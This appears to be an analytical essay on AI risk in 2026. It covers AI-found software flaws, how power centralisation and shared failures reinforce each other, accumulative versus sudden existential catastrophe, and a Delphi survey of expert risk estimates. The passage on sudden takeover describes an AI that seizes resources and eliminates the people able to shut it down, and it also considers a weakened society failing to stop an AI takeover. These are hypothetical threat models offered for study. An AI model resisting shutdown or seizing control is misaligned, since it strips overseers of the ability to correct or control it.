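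If Mythos Preview's lead was typical, an open-weight model with similar skills would have appeared in October or November 2026. A large jump may take longer to copy, and the British agency's findings don't show that attackers have matched Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them the flaw. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers therefore need to write fixes faster and shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

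### How the three conditions feed one another

The events of 2026 are direct evidence for some links between the conditions. In the table, "observed" means the link appeared in at least one of these events, and "plausible" means it has a clear mechanism but no confirmed case among them.

| From | To | How the link works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge asymmetry | Power centralisation | Companies and ministers asked Anthropic for access because they couldn't judge the danger without it | Observed |
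| Power centralisation | Knowledge asymmetry | One company and one government decided which regulators and banks could test the model | Observed |
| Power centralisation | Joint failures | One US order led to the loss of two models for all users on the same day | Observed |
| Joint failures | Knowledge asymmetry | The danger of mass attacks gave Anthropic a reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws | Observed |
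| Knowledge asymmetry | Joint failures | Organisations that learn about a flaw late can all fall to the same attack | Plausible |
| Joint failures | Power centralisation | After a major attack, customers turn to the few firms that can protect them, or the state takes control of releases | Plausible |

It is not certain that ignorance of flaws leads to joint failures. Millions of WordPress sites remained vulnerable after the flaw and its fix were made public, so many owners either missed the news or didn't act on it. There is also no confirmed case of an attack that succeeded because Project Glasswing had left an organisation out.

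Part of the last link appeared in June, when the US government took control of access to Anthropic's newest models. But the government acted before any major attack, because it feared misuse. Anthropic then promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models that greatly advance capabilities relevant to national security. This gave the state more influence over the company but also made the state better informed.

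A concentrated supplier can also reduce joint failures by fixing a flaw for everyone at once, as the developers of PHP and WordPress did. Suppose each repair takes a team two weeks, the average that Anthropic gives for serious flaws. If 1,000 organisations each have a flaw in their own program, the repairs take 2,000 team-weeks. If they all use the same program, one team can write the repair in two weeks, although all 1,000 organisations still have to install it. The shared program can be safer or more dangerous than separate ones, depending on whether the organisations install the fix before they are attacked.

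Secrecy about flaws can also prevent joint failures, if it ends once users have the fix. The PHP leak shortened the period when only the researchers and developers knew about the flaws. The danger of joint failures can reduce knowledge asymmetry. Anthropic briefed the European Commission and agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board because officials were worried about the banks. Open-weight models weaken the leading firms' control over cyber tools, but they also give those tools to attackers.

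The harmful links might form a cycle, though this is still speculative. Secrecy would give a few firms more power, dependence on those firms would lead to larger failures, and the failures would drive more customers to the same firms. An attack would be evidence of the full cycle if it mainly hit organisations without access to the best models and then made them dependent on the companies that controlled those models. Neither Project Glasswing nor the PHP flaws had that result.

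## Whether the damage could become a catastrophe

Most of the harm from the AI outages and software flaws of 2026 lasted hours or weeks. Some researchers think many such harms could still add up to a catastrophe, even if no AI system tries to seize power. But societies often repair the damage from one shock before the next arrives, and sometimes come out better prepared.

People use the word "catastrophe" for very different amounts of harm. Under California's SB 53, more than 50 deaths in a single incident are enough. The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe in 2020 as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation or a dictatorship that never ended would all do that. An AI-assisted attack could easily meet California's definition and still fall far short of Ord's.

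### Sudden takeover or slow decline

Most accounts of AI causing an existential catastrophe describe a sudden one. In one thought experiment, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources and gets rid of the people who might switch it off. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the sudden kind of catastrophe the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event that a stronger society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

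Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake content is everywhere, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust what they read, which makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into wars. The figures are invented, so the scenario can show how these problems might combine but not how likely that is.

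The two hypotheses call for different precautions. A government worried about a sudden takeover would monitor the development of the most advanced systems closely, as inspectors monitor nuclear material. Accumulating harm comes from many ordinary systems, so Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when looking for systemic risk.

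### Harms that make one another worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a related scenario. In it, AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, which make one another much worse and together cause an existential catastrophe or amount to one. Bales considers this plausible enough to study, as NASA studies the ways a space mission could fail, but doesn't claim that it is likely.

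Bales assumes a world much like today's, in which no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, at least with the help of AI tools, and no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. The assumption about pace looks weaker now than it did when Bales finished the paper in February 2025, because AI has since begun to speed up AI research. Faster change would leave less time for repairs, which strengthens Bales's argument.

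Harms can worsen one another by reducing society's ability to respond, and Bales describes four ways this could happen. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Repeated attacks and accidents could use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, which would give them less reason to fix the underlying problems. Disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what the problems are.

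When harms coincide, the expected damage rises only if they change each other's effects. Suppose a cyberattack and a wave of disinformation each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year, and each does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year whether they always coincide or never do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that expected losses add up this way however closely the events are linked, although the links can make a very bad year more likely. Now suppose the disinformation stops people from following emergency instructions, and each event doubles the damage from the other. A year with both then costs $40 billion, and if they always coincide, the expected damage is $4 billion a year.

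Bales sees three ways for such harms to become existential. Power could become concentrated in very few hands and stay there. People could hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody was in control. Or a weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthy one would have prevented. In that third case, slow damage would have made a sudden catastrophe possible, so the accumulative and decisive hypotheses could both be right.

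*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI could make existential catastrophes with other direct causes more likely, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend. Ord calls such an influence a risk factor. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity by itself but could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. If a race to build military AI raised the chance of nuclear war from 1% to 1.5%, AI would account for half a percentage point of that risk, even if it played no part in the decision to launch.

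This claim doesn't depend on superintelligence. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how existing AI and the companies that develop it can change the balance of power among states, and between states and companies or citizens. In 2021, for instance, Australia proposed a law that would make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the two sides reached an agreement. The episode is good evidence that a technology company can put pressure on a state, but such pressure is far less serious than a threat to humanity.

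Bales, like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, deliberately says little about AI's benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks. Their arguments therefore can't show whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

### Damage and repair

The accumulative argument has four premises, each of which needs its own evidence: harms build up, they make society less resilient, a shock then spreads through it, and it fails to recover.

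Whether harms build up depends on how fast people repair them. Suppose a society's capacity to cope starts at 100 points and new harm takes away 5 points a year. If the society repairs half of the outstanding damage each year, the damage never exceeds 10 points. If it repairs only a tenth, the damage approaches 50 points.

The evidence from real cases is mixed. After its faulty update in 2024, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages, so the same mistake should now do less harm. Bales accepts that a dramatic accident could lead to better regulation, which would reduce other harms. But in spring 2026, open-source maintainers were repairing serious flaws far more slowly than Anthropic was reporting them, so known flaws were accumulating.

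People are also slow to repair harm they don't notice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that everyday use of AI can do harm through repetition, even if no single event clearly breaks a rule. Such harm is harder to picture than an attack and may get less attention. But social media also gives us a reason not to assume the worst, since some studies find that its links with well-being differ substantially from person to person.

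Accumulated damage is most dangerous when it reduces a society's ability to make repairs. Suppose a society has a full capacity of 100 points. Each year, new harm removes 5 points, and the society can restore up to 6% of its remaining capacity. At full capacity it can restore 6 points a year, so it stays at 100. After a shock that removes 10 points, it can restore 5.4 points a year and slowly recovers. After a shock that removes 20, it can restore only 4.8, so it keeps declining even after the shock is over.

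Now suppose the yearly harm rises from 5 points to 5.5. The society can still repair all of it at full capacity and looks as healthy as before, but a shock of 10 points is now enough to start a decline. Small harms could therefore turn a survivable shock into an unrecoverable one. The decline may be very slow, though. With 5 points of harm a year, the society that fell to 80 is still above 77 ten years later and takes about 55 years to reach zero, so its people would have decades to reduce the harm or get better at repairing it.

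There is less evidence about whether real societies are becoming more or less resilient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures that could help, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, planning for cyberattacks and teaching people to judge what they see in the media, but finds that current efforts are uneven and largely untested. *Expert Assessment* warns that AI can also erode resilience gradually, for example when the industry depletes water supplies or when societies commit themselves to infrastructure that is hard to change. These findings are reasons for concern, but they don't show how much resilience any society has lost.

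### How far a shock would spread

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the power fails on three continents at once. Few cables connect the grids of different continents, so a blackout on one could hardly cascade to the others. Someone would have to attack the grids on all three, perhaps through a flaw in software they share. This would be a common-cause failure, which utilities could make less likely by using different software or keeping manual controls. The economic effects could still cascade, because markets and supply chains connect continents.

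Sienicki and Sienicki caution that applying Buldyrev and colleagues' model of interdependent networks to real infrastructure requires evidence about what depends on what and which protections would still work. A country may have enough engineers and spare parts but be unable to get them to the right places, because nobody knows who is in charge or which reports to believe.

A cascade can also stop at systems that absorb it, such as a hospital with paper records or a town with its own generator. Anyone who argues that a shock would spread worldwide has to explain why such barriers would fail in so many places during the same crisis.

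### Whether recovery would fail

Even a worldwide disaster is not existential if humanity eventually recovers. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of Covid showed. Close connections make it less likely that a disaster will spare some regions that could then help the others. But Covid is a mixed example, because most of the economies and supply chains it disrupted recovered within a few years.

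Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a disaster from the chance of recovering from it. They write the total existential risk as

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and E is a permanent outcome, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or a lasting loss of human control. Q is the chance of avoiding E if C happens. The last term covers cases where E arrives gradually, without C.

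They give no estimates, but invented figures show how much recovery matters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and Q, the chance of recovering from one, is 99%. Catastrophes then add only 0.1 percentage points to the existential risk. If there is also a 1% chance of permanently losing control without a catastrophe, the total is 1.1%, almost all of it from this gradual route. If Q were only 80%, catastrophes would add 2 percentage points, more than the gradual route.

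Q is very hard to estimate because nobody has seen humanity try to recover from a disaster on this scale. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating a failure to recover by some date as proof that recovery is impossible. A country that is still poor 30 years after a collapse may rebuild later.

They apply the same standard to power centralisation. A few companies or officials may gain great influence over AI, but this alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow. Someone who expects one must also explain how that influence would cause harm and why the means of correcting it would fail. In a democracy, those means include courts, elections and competing companies.

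This is a reasonable demand, and power centralisation comes closer to meeting it than most other harms from AI. Almost everyone wants electricity restored after a blackout, but a small group that has seized control of a state wants to keep it, and may also control the courts and police who could have stopped them. Forethought's 23% estimate and the gradual disempowerment argument describe how this might happen, but both rest on judgement rather than cases. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a real case in which correction has partly worked, since a court struck down one of the two designations.

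Institutions may also adapt before any of this happens. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all developed standards and regulators to manage their dangers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an older example, the change from small groups based on personal relationships to societies of millions with shared rules. It argues that law and institutions will have to adapt again, and that developers should be ready to respond quickly when harm emerges. The earlier change took a very long time, however. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that past adaptation is a good reason for caution in predicting catastrophe, but note that institutions can improve and still fall behind.

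### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* quantifies harms that are very large but mostly not existential. Researchers led by a team from MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

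The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those they knew well. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level included more than 1 million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, and outcomes such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations took no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

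The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
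| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Without further measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance, and five were above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

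Mitigations reduced the figure for power centralisation by 7 percentage points, compared with 9 or 10 points for dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics. The researchers note that higher figures have more room to fall, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because competitive dynamics started lower than power centralisation and fell further. One expert thought power centralisation was especially persistent because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

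The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, with typical ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5. General-purpose AI developers were typically rated 3 or 4. Providers of computing infrastructure and data were the least vulnerable, usually rated 2, although their ratings were higher for a few risks, including cyberattacks and environmental harm. The most vulnerable industries were information, finance and national security.

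For responsibility, by contrast, the experts gave general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, scores of 4 or 5 for most risks, and members of the public only 2 or 3. Air travel is similar in that passengers can die in a crash, but manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. Aviation uses mandatory standards and liability to make them take care. The researchers found that comparable arrangements for AI were new or missing.

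The study defined vulnerability as how exposed a group is to a risk and how much it would suffer, so the low vulnerability of infrastructure providers doesn't mean that their systems rarely fail. When a data centre goes down, its owner may lose a day's revenue, while a customer may lose a service that patients depend on. This fits Bales's concern that people who are protected from harm have less reason to prevent it.

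### How much the percentages can show

The threshold for catastrophic financial loss, $100 billion, was low compared with the other harms at the same level. The researchers first planned a threshold of $10 billion, but raised it after experts in a trial pointed out that some risks already caused more damage than that each year. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, and humanity would clearly recover from it, yet it counted the same as more than 1 million deaths or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The 18.0% for power centralisation could therefore refer mainly to large economic losses, mainly to the end of democracy, or to a mixture, depending on what each expert had in mind.

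The percentages are averages of personal judgements, and a few alarmed experts can raise an average a lot. Suppose 64 of 80 experts give a risk a 5% chance of catastrophic harm and the other 16 give it 70%. The average is 18%, although no expert believes that figure. Experts in the study disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic harm was. The 95% interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether all of them are too worried.

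This sample may have been more worried than most. Some experts volunteered through a public form. The researchers or colleagues invited others, and only a fifth of those invited took part. People may also see the most danger in the risks they study. However, the experts answered in late 2025, before Mythos Preview and the rise in AI-assisted attacks, and might give higher figures for cyberattacks today.

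It would also be wrong to add the risks together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they all described the same event. For risks like these, the figure must lie somewhere in between, because an AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The researchers didn't ask for a combined estimate.

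The effect of mitigations is even less certain. The study left "pragmatic" efforts undefined to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another a new international regulator. The fall from 18.0% to 11% shows that experts expected mitigations to help, but it doesn't identify which policy a government should adopt.

The researchers cite far lower estimates from forecasting tournaments, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are for catastrophes that kill about 800 million people. That is at least 800 times as many deaths as the study's threshold requires, so both sets of figures can be right. Domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters thought a much smaller disaster somewhat more likely than the experts did. Much of the apparent disagreement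 about catastrophe is therefore about how large the harm has to be to count as one.

The Delphi study also can't confirm or refute the accumulative hypothesis. Its experts judged each risk separately and looked only five years ahead, whereas Kasirzadeh's scenario runs until 2040 and depends on the risks making one another worse. A better test would follow the same societies over many years and record how long they took to recover from each failure. If recovery took longer and longer after shocks of similar size, that would suggest that harms were accumulating and resilience was falling.
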